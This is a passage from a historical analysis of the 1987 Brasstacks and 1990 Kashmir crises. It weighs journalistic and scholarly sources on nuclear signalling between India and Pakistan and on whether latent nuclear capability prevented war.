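On 28 January, five days after the hotline reopened, the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar visited Abdul Qadeer Khan at his home in Islamabad. Mushahid Hussain, editor of the Pakistani newspaper The Muslim, had arranged the meeting and came with Nayar. Khan told Nayar that Pakistan had enriched uranium to weapons grade and made nuclear weapons, and that the CIA's claims about a Pakistani bomb were correct.

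Nayar later wrote in his autobiography that he had tricked Khan into saying it, a story Chari recounts in his article on the interview. Nayar pretended that on his way to Pakistan he had met Homi Sethna, a leading figure in India's nuclear programme, who told him not to waste his time on a Pakistani bomb because Pakistan had "neither the men nor the materials" to build one. Khan lost his temper and boasted that Pakistan had the bomb. He warned that Pakistan would use it if India ever cornered the country again as it had in 1971.

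Chari doubts that a man in Khan's position would have fallen for so crude a trick in front of two senior journalists. He also thinks it unlikely that the Pakistani army, which guarded the programme closely, knew nothing of the visit. In 2013 the Indian Express alleged that General Beg had planned it to show off the deterrent, and that Khan then said far more than he was supposed to. The former Dawn editor remembers that people in Islamabad attributed the meeting to Beg's superior, General K. M. Arif, who was responsible for the programme's security. But Chari finds that neither Arif nor Zia seems to have known of the meeting or approved it. Nayar, however, said that he had come to Pakistan for Hussain's wedding celebrations and that Hussain offered him the interview as a present.

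The newspaper text is less reliable than a record of a conversation. Nayar admitted that most of it came almost word for word from an article Khan had published in Dawn, which Khan had suggested he use. But he insisted that he had reported Khan's statement about the bomb accurately.

The Observer in London published the interview on 1 March. Nayar had spent the intervening weeks offering it to several newspapers, and several people who knew the story told Chari that Nayar wanted the best price. Pakistani officials then organised a denial, in which Khan called the interview "false and concocted". Hussain told a British reporter that he had set up the meeting, and Khan had to admit that it had taken place, though he called it a chat during a social visit. Junejo, who had known nothing about it, was furious and threatened to shut down The Muslim. Hussain resigned. According to Feroz Hassan Khan's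 history of the programme, which Chari summarises, Zia reprimanded the scientist and took the weapons work away from his laboratory.

If the army had approved the signal, there would have been little reason to punish the man who delivered it. The punishment makes more sense if Khan acted alone or went well beyond his instructions. Either way, an Indian official would have had trouble telling whether the threat came from the Pakistani state.

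Krepon and Dowling write that nobody privately conveyed the threat to Indian leaders during the crisis, but Chari found evidence to the contrary. An official at the Indian embassy in Islamabad told Chari that Nayar had asked for an urgent meeting with the ambassador, S. K. Singh, and that he himself had picked Nayar up from his hotel and taken him there. Other accounts also place Nayar at the embassy immediately after the interview. When asked, Hussain did not believe for a moment that Nayar could have kept such a secret.

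Nayar was evasive when Chari asked him about this, and gave the impression that he had told nobody. The embassy official's account is more convincing, because he described a specific journey and had no obvious reason to invent it. So the ambassador probably heard the threat at once. A cable from Singh to New Delhi would show when Gandhi and Sundarji heard it, but Chari cites none and assumes the embassy passed the message on.

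### Did the threat deter India?

*Brasstacks and Beyond*, which Chari wrote with four other scholars, concludes that "the nuclear question was not a real issue" during the exercise. According to the study, people feared at the time that an accident or a misunderstanding would start a large conventional war. The study also concludes that Khan's message probably had no effect on the crisis, which had passed by 28 January.

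| Date | Events in the crisis | Nuclear messages |
|---|---|---|
| January, exact day uncertain | Both armies deploy near the border | Noorani warns S. K. Singh |
| 23 January | The hotline reopens and both sides agree to talk | |
| 28 January | Both sides prepare for talks while still deploying troops | Khan threatens use of the bomb |
| By 4 February | Zia agrees to withdraw an armoured division | |
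| By 18 February | Troops begin to leave a sector in Kashmir | |
| 1 March | | The Observer publishes the interview |
| 2 March | The two sides agree to withdraw along the whole frontier | |
| 30 March | | Time carries Zia's statement |

Khan's threat came too late to explain the decision to talk on 23 January. The published version appeared only a day before the final agreement, too late to affect the first withdrawals. But the study's statement that the crisis had passed by 28 January is a little too strong. Large forces still faced each other twelve days later, and a threat passed on by the embassy could have influenced India's actions in February.

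The order of concessions makes this unlikely. Zia gave up an armoured division's position first, in return for a vague promise, and apparently against his generals' advice. He acted as if he feared losing a war, even though India had probably just received the threat that was meant to protect him.

The evidence on Indian beliefs points the same way. According to the study, Sundarji later said that Pakistan had been far from having a deliverable weapon. On the invented figures used earlier for an invasion, even a one-in-fifty chance that Pakistan could deliver a bomb would have wiped out India's expected gain, so Sundarji would have had to be almost certain that it could not to expect a gain from invading. He may have been less sure at the time than he later claimed, since an exercise against a country without a bomb looks less reckless. Gandhi's opinion counted for more and is harder to establish,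 but Indian leaders did not receive what they took as confirmation of Pakistani devices until the spring of 1988. Jasjit Singh, who had no reason to play down the threat, dated Pakistan's ability to deliver a weapon to late 1987.

A more serious argument for treating Brasstacks as a nuclear crisis does not depend on Khan's interview. Indian officials had followed Pakistan's enrichment programme in detail since 1979, and some Pakistani insiders date a first device to 1983 or 1984. On this view, Indian leaders could hardly have planned a war in 1987 without considering the bomb. That is reasonable, but they could have considered the bomb without being deterred by it, and knowing about the programme could have made an early war look more attractive.

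Pakistan may also have sent a warning before Khan did. Singh, the ambassador whom Nayar visited, recalled that Zain Noorani, Pakistan's minister of state for foreign affairs, told him at a meeting in January that Pakistan could inflict "unacceptable damage" on northern India and beyond, and did not deny that he meant Bombay. Sharma, citing DasGupta's biography, reports that Zia also conveyed a warning that Pakistan could do India serious damage if attacked. These may be two accounts of one message.

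An official warning to an ambassador is a much better signal than an outburst to a journalist. If Noorani gave the warning before 23 January, it could have influenced India's decision to talk. But Krepon and Dowling give only the month, and the account rests on Singh's memory. The threat is also ambiguous, because Noorani may have meant an attack with conventional bombs on the Trombay research centre, as in the reported warning of 1983. In public, according to World Sikh News (1987), Noorani warned only that Pakistan would retaliate if Indian troops were not withdrawn.

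Beg's troop movements explain the peace in 1987 better than the nuclear capability he later credited, because they came before the talks and Indian leaders visibly reacted to them. The former Dawn editor writes that some Pakistanis credited the troop movements at the time, and that nobody could definitively link the peace to the interview.

### Zia's statement and the aftermath

On 30 March, after the withdrawal agreements, Zia told Time magazine that "Pakistan has the capability to build the Bomb whenever it wishes," but that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. Chari thinks Zia was responding to India's confidence that Pakistan lacked the ability. The statement was more useful than Khan's because it came from the head of state and Pakistan did not have to deny it. Zia also did not claim that Pakistan had a device, so his statement did not endanger the next Pressler certificate.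 Khan's interview had already led legislators in Washington to toughen the conditions for aid.

Zia's statement came too late to end the crisis, but it may have affected how India planned for the next one. K. Subrahmanyam thought that Sundarji's exercise had given Pakistan "a very convenient cover" to unveil its nuclear weapons. The summary of *Brasstacks and Beyond* says that the crisis probably led Pakistan to weaponize, and a later book by Chari, Cheema and Cohen concludes that the interview accelerated both countries' programmes. That conclusion is more plausible for Pakistan, which had just seen how large an army India could assemble near its border. Gandhi did not order an arsenal until March 1989, two years after the crisis and a year after the reports of Pakistani devices, so those reports probably influenced him more than anything Khan or Zia said in 1987.

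## The Kashmir crisis of 1990

V. P. Singh replaced Rajiv Gandhi as prime minister on 2 December 1989. Gandhi had made him defence minister during the Brasstacks crisis. Singh's minority government needed the votes of the BJP, a Hindu nationalist party that wanted a harder line on Pakistan. Benazir Bhutto's government in Islamabad was just as weak, and she shared power with President Ghulam Ishaq Khan and General Beg, who now headed the army. Within weeks both governments faced a revolt in Kashmir that neither had foreseen.

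### The uprising

Robert Oakley, the American ambassador in Islamabad, remembered that Indian and Pakistani ministers met several times in 1989 and never raised Kashmir. Singh hoped to conciliate the state and chose a Kashmiri Muslim, Mufti Mohammed Sayeed, as home minister. On 8 December militants kidnapped Sayeed's daughter. Several Indian officials competed to negotiate with the kidnappers. This suggested to the militants and their supporters in Pakistan that the new government was divided, and attacks on Indian forces grew bolder.

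Chari and colleagues report wide agreement that India's own failures in Kashmir were the main cause of the revolt. Pakistan then aided it through a growing number of training camps and the active involvement of the ISI, its main intelligence service. Some Pakistani army officers talked privately of the nuclear programme as an umbrella under which they could take Kashmir from India. War was most likely to start with an Indian attack on the camps. Pakistan might then respond with its army and, if the fighting went badly, turn to whatever nuclear weapon it had.

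The day after the kidnapping, Pakistan began the largest military exercise in its history, Zarb-i-Momin ("Sword of the Believer"). The timing was a coincidence. About 200,000 soldiers took part in Pakistani Punjab. The exercise copied much of Brasstacks and tested a policy Beg called "offensive defense", under which the army would carry the fighting into India at the start of a war.

India reacted much as Pakistan had in 1987. General V. N. Sharma, the Indian army chief, believed that Pakistani tank units had stayed near the border after the exercise to support the militants. Senior Pakistani officers say the troops returned to their usual stations within about five weeks. Indian intelligence agencies also thought that Pakistan's two strike corps had not left their peacetime bases, but the prime minister's office decided to plan for the army's more alarming assessment.

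### Yaqub Khan in New Delhi

Bhutto first sent the diplomat Abdul Sattar as a conciliatory envoy. He found Singh and his foreign minister, Inder Gujral, untroubled about Kashmir. The Indians thought little of his mission because Pakistan's own foreign ministry had told them not to take him too seriously.

Her foreign minister, Sahibzada Yaqub Khan, brought India a harsher message in early 1990. A cabinet committee had instructed him to be tough, but he had asked for latitude because he feared starting a needless crisis. He met Gujral, then Singh, then Gujral again after a dinner at which the two foreign ministers exchanged verses by Faiz Ahmed Faiz. Gujral recited lines about lovers who had lost each other, and Yaqub Khan answered with lines about lovers separated by circumstances, which some Indians took as a warning. He reportedly also said that "the clouds are roaring with thunder". According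 to one Pakistani account, he gave India a deadline and said that the subcontinent would be "set on fire" if India missed it.

Nobody has established that he was talking about nuclear weapons. Some observers thought him too cultivated to make crude threats, while others thought his manner made him ideal for delivering an indirect one. There is better evidence that the Indians understood him to mean nuclear weapons. Singh later asked the air force whether it could be certain of stopping a surprise nuclear attack. The officers said it could not, because a suitable aircraft could evade radar by flying at treetop height. They told him that India would need a nuclear deterrent. They probably did not know that India already had a weapons programme, because the scientists had not yet shown the air force their prototype.

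Singh was asking about q, the chance that Pakistan could deliver a weapon, and the answer would have raised his estimate. But the warning did not make India more accommodating. The cabinet decided to respond with a warning of its own, and Gujral told Yaqub Khan at their second meeting that Pakistan should keep out of Kashmir.

### A thousand years and a thousand hours

On 13 March Bhutto travelled to the Pakistani side of Kashmir, promised a "thousand-year war" in support of the militants and announced a $4 million fund for them. In one Urdu speech she chopped the name of Jagmohan, the Indian governor, into syllables to suggest that she would like to do the same to him. Indian officials compared her English and Urdu speeches and found the Urdu ones far more threatening.

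Singh answered in parliament on 10 April. He urged Indians to be "psychologically prepared" for war and asked whether those who talked of a thousand years of fighting would last a thousand hours. He said that if Pakistan deployed nuclear weapons, India would have to match them. The BJP wanted the army to destroy the training camps. Rajiv Gandhi, now in opposition, said he knew "what is in the pipeline" and asked whether the government had the guts to act. He may have been alluding to the secret arsenal he had ordered the year before.

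India did not attack the camps, although in 1965 it had responded to infiltration by sending troops across the ceasefire line. K. Subrahmanyam later attributed the difference to nuclear weapons.

### What the attachés found

Beg told his corps commanders on 11 April that India had up to 100,000 men within fifty miles of the border in Rajasthan. He was referring to Mahajan, a firing range where two newly equipped Indian tank units had been training since February. After Brasstacks, Pakistani planners found it hard to believe that an Indian exercise in that desert was only an exercise, and in early April they asked Washington to check, in requests that one American official called "panic stricken".

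India let military attachés from the US embassy in New Delhi name fifteen or twenty sites and count the tanks garaged there, and their counterparts in Pakistan made similar tours. The table compares each side's fears with the findings of the attachés and of Chari and colleagues.

| Force | What the other side feared | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| Indian tanks at Mahajan | A strike force of up to 100,000 men | Normal seasonal training, behind a canal the tanks could not cross without bridging equipment |
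| India's two strike corps | An attack that would cut off Sindh | Both at their usual bases |
| Indian reinforcements in Kashmir | An attack on Pakistani Kashmir | One extra division, without its artillery, and paramilitary forces |
| Pakistan's two strike corps | A sudden attack on Indian Punjab or Kashmir | Neither on the move |
| Pakistan's forward air bases | Bases ready for war | Bases not opened, although the air force was on high alert |

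The crisis was therefore much milder militarily than Brasstacks, when Pakistan had moved both its strike corps towards the border. Neither army cancelled leave or called up reserves. Naresh Chandra, the Indian defence secretary who also secretly directed the weapons programme, went to Islamabad to say "we are not moving". Gujral and Yaqub Khan met again in New York on 25 April and quickly agreed to keep the military hotlines and other channels open. Chari and colleagues consider this meeting a turning point. They also report that the tanks left Mahajan in April, when the desert became too hot for them.

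### Hersh's account

In his New Yorker article *On the Nuclear Edge*, the journalist Seymour Hersh (1993) placed the worst danger a month later. He wrote that by late May the Bush administration was convinced that India and Pakistan were on the brink of a nuclear exchange. American intelligence estimated that Pakistan had six to ten nuclear weapons. Richard Kerr, then the CIA's deputy director, told Hersh that the crisis was "far more frightening than the Cuban missile crisis".

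The Sunday Times of London had published parts of the story before Hersh, on 27 May 1990, and the Los Angeles Times' *1990 India-Pakistan Nuclear Showdown Detailed in Magazine* notes that in January 1992 the paper had reported a near-confrontation. Hersh plainly did not make the story up, but all these reports may come from the same few officials.

Hersh's most serious claim is that Beg ordered technicians at Kahuta to assemble nuclear weapons. He cited intelligence from early spring, perhaps a National Security Agency intercept, that sources called a hundred percent reliable. Beg was supposedly ready to use the weapons if India invaded. Oakley and William Clark, the ambassador in New Delhi, both denied knowing of such an intercept. Beg has rejected the story and, according to *When Robert M. Gates came calling* (Varadarajan, 2006), denies that Pakistan had a fully assembled weapon at the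 time.

However, American officials who followed the intelligence told Chari and colleagues that they had seen such reports but had not taken them as proof that a nuclear war was coming. Abraham (1993), in *Indo-Pakistan Nuclear “Crisis”, CIA and Mr. Hersh*, asks why the CIA, which had first-hand information about the work at Kahuta, did not use its informers to settle the matter. That question remains unanswered. There was probably a report of an order, but nobody has proved or disproved that Beg gave one.

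The evidence for a convoy is stronger. American satellites reportedly photographed heavily guarded trucks leaving Kahuta for military airfields, and there were signs that Pakistan had evacuated the plant. Oakley told Hersh that the Americans "never had any hard indications" that warheads had reached an air base, but added, "You could guess that." He also said that Pakistan might have evacuated Kahuta because it feared an Indian attack there. At a later discussion held by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, Colonel Don Jones, the American air attaché in Islamabad, reminded Oakley of the time "when we found out the trucks were being moved". Jones thought that people had exaggerated the episode. Two of Hersh's critics thus came close to confirming that there were trucks, though what the trucks carried is unknown.

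Hersh also reported that senior analysts believed Pakistan had put nuclear warheads on its F-16s. Jones called this "the silliest allegation I read in the article". He said the aircraft were in shelters, and a camera would have had to see through three feet of concrete. His objection rules out a photograph of an armed F-16 on the runway, but an F-16 could still have been armed inside a shelter. The claim is improbable mainly because Pakistan's F-16s may not yet have been able to carry a nuclear bomb, though no one has disproved it.

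Finally, Hersh linked these reports to the decision to send Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, to the region in May. Chari and colleagues think this link can be neither proved nor disproved. Officials in the embassies and at the National Security Council were more worried about a drift towards war in the autumn, since heat and then the monsoon would hamper armies until then. In Varadarajan's article, Subrahmanyam suggests instead that Gates went to warn Pakistan that Washington knew it had restarted uranium enrichment, and that President Bush would stop certifying it under the Pressler Amendment. That would fit Bush's refusal to certify in October, but only if enrichment had resumed early in 1990, and other accounts date the restart to after the crisis.

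Scholars have mostly sided with the ambassadors. Varadarajan names the political scientist Devin Hagerty among those who dispute Hersh's version, and Chari and colleagues, after interviews in all three countries, call it "largely inaccurate". Hersh's claims about India are another reason for caution. He wrote that India had a "far more extensive nuclear arsenal" ready to retaliate, and that General Sundarji had included tactical nuclear bombs in Brasstacks, but India probably had no bomb it could reliably deliver in either crisis. Because American intelligence had watched Pakistan much more closely, these mistakes do not refute his claims about Pakistan, but they suggest that some of his sources were overconfident.

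Abraham complained that nobody seemed to have asked the Indians and Pakistanis whether they had felt they were in a crisis. This is a little unfair, because Hersh says he interviewed officials from both countries. But most of the people he quotes are American, and many spoke anonymously. Even a retired American official told him that "there was a lot of oversell going on".

### Did Pakistan stage the convoy?

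Chari and colleagues consider whether the Pakistani preparations were a bluff meant for American satellites to detect. According to the writers Burrows and Windrem, some intelligence officials later took this idea seriously because the evidence was "almost unbelievably explicit".

Pakistan had a motive for displaying nuclear preparations. Its leaders feared that India would attack through Rajasthan and cut off Sindh, and unlike India, Pakistan had never tested a nuclear device. A display might have alarmed Washington enough to restrain India, or at least to tell India what American satellites had detected. South Africa had reportedly influenced American policy in a similar way a few years earlier. The heavy guard on the trucks is also consistent with a deliberate display. One of Hersh's anonymous sources thought the Pakistanis had mistakenly used more security than they needed, but the extra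 guards would have helped if they wanted the Americans to notice. Oakley remembered that the ISI "was putting out all sorts of messages".

No Pakistani participant has admitted to a bluff, and no witness who knew what was in the trucks has come forward. The satellite pictures cannot show whether the nuclear preparations were real, because a good imitation would look the same from orbit. An evacuation of Kahuta would also have put guarded trucks on the road.

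A bluff would also have put American aid at risk under the Pressler Amendment. Pakistan's leaders might have accepted that risk if they expected an invasion, but several senior officers told Chari and colleagues that they had not thought war inevitable. A precautionary evacuation seems at least as likely as a bluff, and it doesn't assume that anyone planned a deception.

The trucks probably did not deter India directly, whatever they carried, because there is no evidence that Indian leaders knew of any preparations for a nuclear strike. The convoy could have restrained India only by prompting Washington to intervene. If Pakistan staged the convoy and it brought Gates to the region, the catalytic posture worked without a usable weapon. That would be evidence for deterrence through a third party, but not for the claim that an unassembled bomb deters the country it is meant for.

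It would also show that a bluffing state has little control over the result. Pakistan would presumably have wanted the Americans to put pressure on India, but Gates put more pressure on Pakistan.

### The Gates mission

The White House announced the mission on 15 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Sending Envoy to Calm Kashmir Strife* (1990). Gates, a career CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, flew in from talks in Moscow. Bhutto was touring the Middle East. American officials say they offered to meet her in several places there, but she maintains that her government kept the offers from her. Gates spent sixteen hours in Islamabad, according to a press report that Sikh Heritage Education reproduces. He met President Ghulam Ishaq Khan and Beg on 20 May.

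He told them that the American military had war-gamed every possible conflict between the two countries, that Pakistan won none of them, and that it could expect no American help if war came. He urged Pakistan to stop supporting the militants, avoid threatening deployments and tone down its language. By one account, he also told the president that the United States had hard evidence that Pakistan had crossed the nuclear line. Ghulam Ishaq Khan insisted that Pakistan gave the Kashmiris only political support, but the Americans left believing that Pakistan would close the training camps.

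Gates passed on this promise in New Delhi the next day. He asked India to stop interfering in Sindh and to improve human rights in Kashmir, and he said that India would win a war but that its losses would outweigh its gains. Gates later wrote that he had also warned the Indians that a war might go nuclear. Subrahmanyam, quoted by Varadarajan, recalls that Gates "didn't even mention the N word". Gates should know what he said, but he also had an interest in making his mission sound important.

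He offered both governments American satellite information to verify a withdrawal from the border, but neither accepted. One American suspected that the two intelligence services disliked the idea because the information might have contradicted what they were telling their own leaders.

American intelligence put the chance of war at 10 to 20 percent. Gates told Hersh he was convinced that any war would be nuclear, which would make the chance of nuclear war the same. Other officials thought only that a war might go nuclear. If, say, one such war in five did, the chance would be 2 to 4 percent, which is still high enough to justify sending an envoy. Some Americans had also thought about how to limit a nuclear exchange. Abraham cites a suggestion in Hersh's article that, if war broke out, Washington should steer Pakistan towards attacking the Indian nuclear plant at Tarapur instead of New Delhi,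 so that India could respond by striking Kahuta. He calls this reasoning pathological.

### Whether the mission mattered

Two weeks after Gates left, the crisis was over. In early June India announced that it was withdrawing armoured forces and proposed confidence-building measures, including advance information about exercises and more contact between local commanders. The two governments agreed on most of them a year later. Clark thought both governments had used Gates's visit as an excuse to back down, and he recalled Singh and other senior Indians telling him it had been useful. Sattar also praised it as preventive diplomacy.

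Early assessments were much gloomier. On 24 May an unnamed American official told reporters that the situation was "deteriorating very rapidly and ominously", and three days later the Sunday Times wrote that the mission had failed.

The order of events makes it hard to believe that Gates prevented an imminent war. The foreign ministers had agreed to reduce tensions almost a month before he arrived. If the tanks at Mahajan had already left in April, India's June announcement either concerned other units or described something that had largely happened. Chari and colleagues give at least as much credit to the two ambassadors and their attachés, who had been reassuring each side about the other's forces for months. Gates has said that such missions can work only when neither side really wants war. He may still have helped prevent the autumn war that American analysts feared, but no one can know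 whether it would have happened.

Little new evidence has emerged since. In The Diplomat's *The Forgotten India-Pakistan Nuclear Crisis* (2015), a retired Indian commodore complained that little had come out after the first accounts and called for a review while the participants were still alive. British records declassified in July 2018 add some detail about the following months. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *India* (2018) catalogues a telegram from New Delhi reporting that Rajiv Gandhi thought the risk of war was receding, and a minute in which the British defence secretary agreed to seek an international arms embargo on both countries if they went to war. Both documents come from a file that begins on 1 June 1990, so ministers in London were still preparing for a possible war after Gates had gone home.

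The British file on the crisis, which runs to 25 May 1990, is still closed, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation gives 2027 as the date for reconsidering the closure. The file may show what Washington told Britain about Kahuta.

### What each side thought the other had

India's soldiers and officials trusted their conventional strength and doubted that Pakistan had a weapon it could use. A top-secret Indian analysis described the Pakistani nuclear threat as "not very significant", although the air force went on alert. General Sharma later said there had been "a lot of bluff and bluster" from Pakistan, and that India had answered in the same way.

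Pakistani officials made the opposite mistake and thought India's nuclear programme far more advanced than it was. They feared the Indian army less than they had in 1987. American aid had strengthened Pakistan's forces, and Pakistani officers claimed that their army could now sustain a war for forty days instead of eleven. They also knew that the revolt in Kashmir was tying down many of India's troops.

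India's political leaders seem to have been more worried than their advisers. Singh and Gujral had heard Yaqub Khan in person, and Chari and colleagues think the two men came away believing a war was quite likely and might be nuclear. The experience may explain why Gujral supported the nuclear weapons programme when he later became prime minister.

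## Did latent capability prevent war?

Unassembled nuclear weapons kept the peace in 1987 and 1990 only if one country wanted to attack, believed that the other could produce a nuclear weapon in time, feared that the other would use it, and held back for that reason.

### Four premises

The table applies these premises to both crises. India has two columns because its leaders and their beliefs changed between 1987 and 1990.

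| Premise | India, 1987 | India, 1990 | Pakistan, both crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted to attack | Perhaps General Sundarji; little sign that Rajiv Gandhi did | The BJP wanted to destroy the training camps; the government did not try | No sign that it wanted a full-scale war |
| It believed in the other's capability | Doubtful | A few devices at most, probably not deliverable | Yes, and it overestimated India's |
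| It feared nuclear use | No good evidence | V. P. Singh and Gujral, probably; most of their advisers, no | Unclear |
| It held back for that reason | Unlikely | Possible, but disputed | No evidence |

Brasstacks offers weak support for the claim that latent capability prevented war. If Sundarji wanted a war, he wanted it because Pakistan had not yet finished its bomb, and A. Q. Khan's threat came after the two governments had agreed to talk. Pakistan's restraint is also weak support. Pakistani officials overestimated how advanced India's arsenal was, but they also expected to lose a long conventional war, so they would have had good reason not to start one even if India had had no nuclear programme.

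The Kashmir crisis is harder to judge. Chari and colleagues found that few people in either country had expected a full-scale war. The Indian soldiers and intelligence officers they interviewed strongly denied having counted a nuclear threat when they estimated Pakistan's strength. Singh and Gujral were more alarmed after Yaqub Khan's visit, so the premises about belief and fear may hold for the two men whose decision mattered most. It is much less clear that they would have sent the army into Pakistani Kashmir if Pakistan had had no nuclear programme.

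Many Pakistanis are sure that the bomb deterred India, a belief that Chari and colleagues call part of the country's "nuclear folklore". Pakistanis have claimed successes in 1984, 1987, 1990 and 1999. The claim about 1984 can hardly be right, because by the CIA's estimate Pakistan did not yet have enough uranium for a bomb. General Beg has undermined the claim about 1990 himself. He says that Pakistan's capability stopped India from attacking that year, but he has also said that the Pakistanis were not even thinking of war and that the Americans had exaggerated the danger.

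### The case for deterrence

Devin Hagerty, the political scientist who disputed Hersh's account of 1990, makes a more careful case. He thinks war was a real possibility that year, and that each government held back because it knew the other could build nuclear weapons and that any fighting might escalate. This is existential deterrence applied to unassembled weapons. His argument doesn't depend on the convoy Hersh described, a nuclear alert or an explicit threat.

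His argument can also hold if India had doubts about Pakistan's bomb, because even a small chance of losing a city can outweigh the gain from an invasion.

In *Nuclear deterrence in South Asia*, Hagerty also counts two preventive attacks on nuclear facilities, Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the coalition's air war against Iraq in 1991. The attackers did not fear nuclear reprisal in either case. He writes that no leader of a nuclear-weapon state has launched a preemptive first strike where nuclear retaliation was possible. He admits that there are few cases. A preemptive first strike is also meant to destroy nuclear weapons, while the Indian debate in 1990 was about striking guerrilla camps. And India did not bomb Kahuta in the early 1980s, when it had no nuclear reprisal to fear, so Indian leaders must have had other reasons for restraint.

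Hagerty's book *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation* covers both crises, and its publisher describes the conclusion as "grounds for optimism" about a South Asia with declared arsenals. William Martel and William Pendley, writing in the collection edited by Johnson and Lewis, likewise thought that proliferation had probably limited conflict between India and Pakistan.

K. Subrahmanyam supported the same conclusion by comparing 1990 with 1965. In 1965, Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir in Operation Gibraltar. India sent its army across the ceasefire line to destroy their assembly points, and the fighting grew into full-scale war. In 1990, he wrote, Pakistan again infiltrated Kashmir on a massive scale, but India fought the militants on its own territory. He attributed the difference to both sides' awareness that either could assemble nuclear weapons at short notice.

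The comparison between 1965 and 1990 is a good one in some ways, because the two countries, the territory and the kind of provocation were the same. But twenty-five years had passed, and by 1990 the Indian army also faced a revolt by Kashmiris themselves, which it could not have ended by destroying camps across the line dividing Kashmir. India had also learned in 1965 that crossing the line could start a much larger war, which gave it a reason for restraint whether or not Pakistan had a bomb.

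The insurgency in Indian Punjab allows a comparison closer in time. Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, describes how Zia's government began helping Sikh rebels there in the 1980s. India did not invade Pakistan to stop this. It fought the rebels at home and eventually held the Brasstacks exercise, which Ganguly thinks was partly meant to warn Pakistan to stop interfering. Much of this restraint came before Pakistan had enough uranium for a bomb, so a Pakistani nuclear deterrent cannot explain that early restraint.

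Sundarji's testimony is more direct. India's declared strategy was to answer Pakistani provocation in Kashmir with an offensive on the plains of Punjab. Sundarji said he had no doubt that Indian leaders had "hesitated" to do this "because of the nuclear equation". He suspected that many of the three earlier wars would not have happened if both countries had had a nuclear capability. Chari and colleagues also quote a remark attributed to another senior Indian general, that Pakistan's capability had ended the old scenario of Indian tanks crossing the Indus at the Sukkur barrage and cutting Pakistan in two.

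Sundarji knew the army's plans well, and an Indian general had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of Pakistan's bomb. But he no longer commanded the army in 1990. He also wanted India to have a nuclear deterrent, and his argument for one was stronger if deterrence worked. In 1987 he had dismissed Pakistan's capability. His two statements are consistent if Pakistan's programme, or his opinion of it, changed after Brasstacks, but then his testimony is evidence of deterrence only in the 1990 crisis. General Sharma, who commanded the army in 1990, thought Pakistan was bluffing.

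Before 1990, few Indian analysts publicly accepted that nuclear capabilities would prevent a war with Pakistan. According to Chari and colleagues, the 1990 crisis changed this, and most of India's pro-nuclear strategists came to cite it as an example of deterrence. They may have learned something from the crisis or found it a useful argument for an Indian bomb. In a more recent Indian account, *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) writes that nuclear deterrence has "undoubtedly" helped to prevent a full-scale conflict since the 1998 tests, but he says only that some nuclear signalling took place in 1987 and 1990.

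### Other reasons not to fight

The simplest explanation other than deterrence is that neither government intended to attack. In February 1987 the Indian tanks in the desert were out of position for an invasion, and in April 1990 both countries' strike corps were at their bases. Chari and colleagues conclude that the existence of nuclear capabilities in 1990 "does not appear to have been a determining factor" in preventing a wider war.

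They give more weight to unrest inside each country. An Indian army at war with Pakistan would have had to fight from Kashmir and Punjab, where much of the population was hostile to it. Pakistan had the same problem in Sindh, the province most exposed to an attack from Rajasthan. When India seemed to threaten Sindh in 1987, the Pakistani army took advantage of India's weakness by moving towards Punjab. A strength of this explanation is that it covers both crises. The leaders of both countries also remembered how a revolt in East Pakistan had led to the war of 1971.

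Weak government is a less convincing explanation. Chari and colleagues think that political confusion in New Delhi and Islamabad slowed the drift to war in 1990, but they report that many Americans expected war partly because both governments were weak. Prime ministers who depended on hardline allies could not risk looking soft. Weakness could account for a war as well as for the peace, so it doesn't explain much. It also doesn't apply to 1987, when Zia had been in power for almost ten years and Gandhi had a huge parliamentary majority.

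The weather, too, could help explain the absence of war only in 1990, since the desert was cool enough to fight in during January 1987. Even in 1990, the summer heat could only have postponed a war, and none began that autumn.

War would also have been expensive. Both governments were trying to open their economies in 1990 and did not want to frighten foreign investors. This may have discouraged war, although Chari and colleagues point out that the same risk apparently did little to restrain Pakistan before the Kargil fighting of 1999.

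Other countries pressed both sides to avoid a war. In 1990 the Cold War was ending, and neither India nor Pakistan could be sure who would support it. Moscow declined an American proposal for a joint appeal but quietly encouraged the two governments to talk, and Ambassador Oakley said that China had also asked them to back off. Ganguly credits the American ambassador in Islamabad and the Soviet ambassador in New Delhi with resolving the 1987 crisis. The American diplomats claimed less for themselves, and this explanation leaves out Zia's decision to withdraw an armoured division first.

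The diplomatic explanation partly overlaps with the nuclear one. According to Chari and colleagues, Washington thought the risk of war in 1990 was fairly low but acted because nuclear weapons were involved. If the embassies' work and the Gates mission helped to keep the peace, Pakistan's nuclear programme also helped by worrying the Americans into acting, as in Narang's catalytic theory.

### Did the bomb make Pakistan bolder?

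S. Paul Kapur, another American political scientist, agrees that Pakistani leaders thought the bomb protected them, and argues in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (2008) that this made South Asia more dangerous. In his account, Pakistan fought India to a stalemate over Kashmir in 1948 and 1965, but after the defeat of 1971 its leaders concluded that another war could be a catastrophe and stopped challenging India in Kashmir. By the late 1980s, the nuclear programme had made them more confident that India would not invade, so they could challenge it again.

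Kapur considers the nuclear capability one of several reasons, as important as the others. The uprising gave Pakistan an opportunity, the war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan gave it a model, and the end of the Cold War gave its leaders some hope that the rest of the world would take more interest in Kashmir.

His best evidence is his 2004 interview with Benazir Bhutto. She doubted that Pakistan had originally developed the capability with Kashmir in mind, but said it soon became useful there. Her government realised it could support "a low-scale insurgency" without provoking a full-scale war, because for India such a war "would have meant suicide". She also said that in 1989 the army had shown her a plan to occupy the mountain peaks around Kargil and cut off the Indian troops on the Siachen glacier. The officers were confident that Pakistan's nuclear capability would keep India from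 responding with a conventional war. Bhutto said she rejected the plan because Pakistan lacked the political and diplomatic resources to benefit from it.

Bhutto had reason to present herself as more prudent than her generals, and in office she knew little about the nuclear programme. But others, including some who disagree with Kapur's conclusion, report the same belief among Pakistani officers. Ganguly thinks nuclear weapons have made South Asia more stable, but in a passage Kapur quotes, he accepts that Pakistan's "incipient nuclear capabilities" emboldened its army to aid the insurgency.

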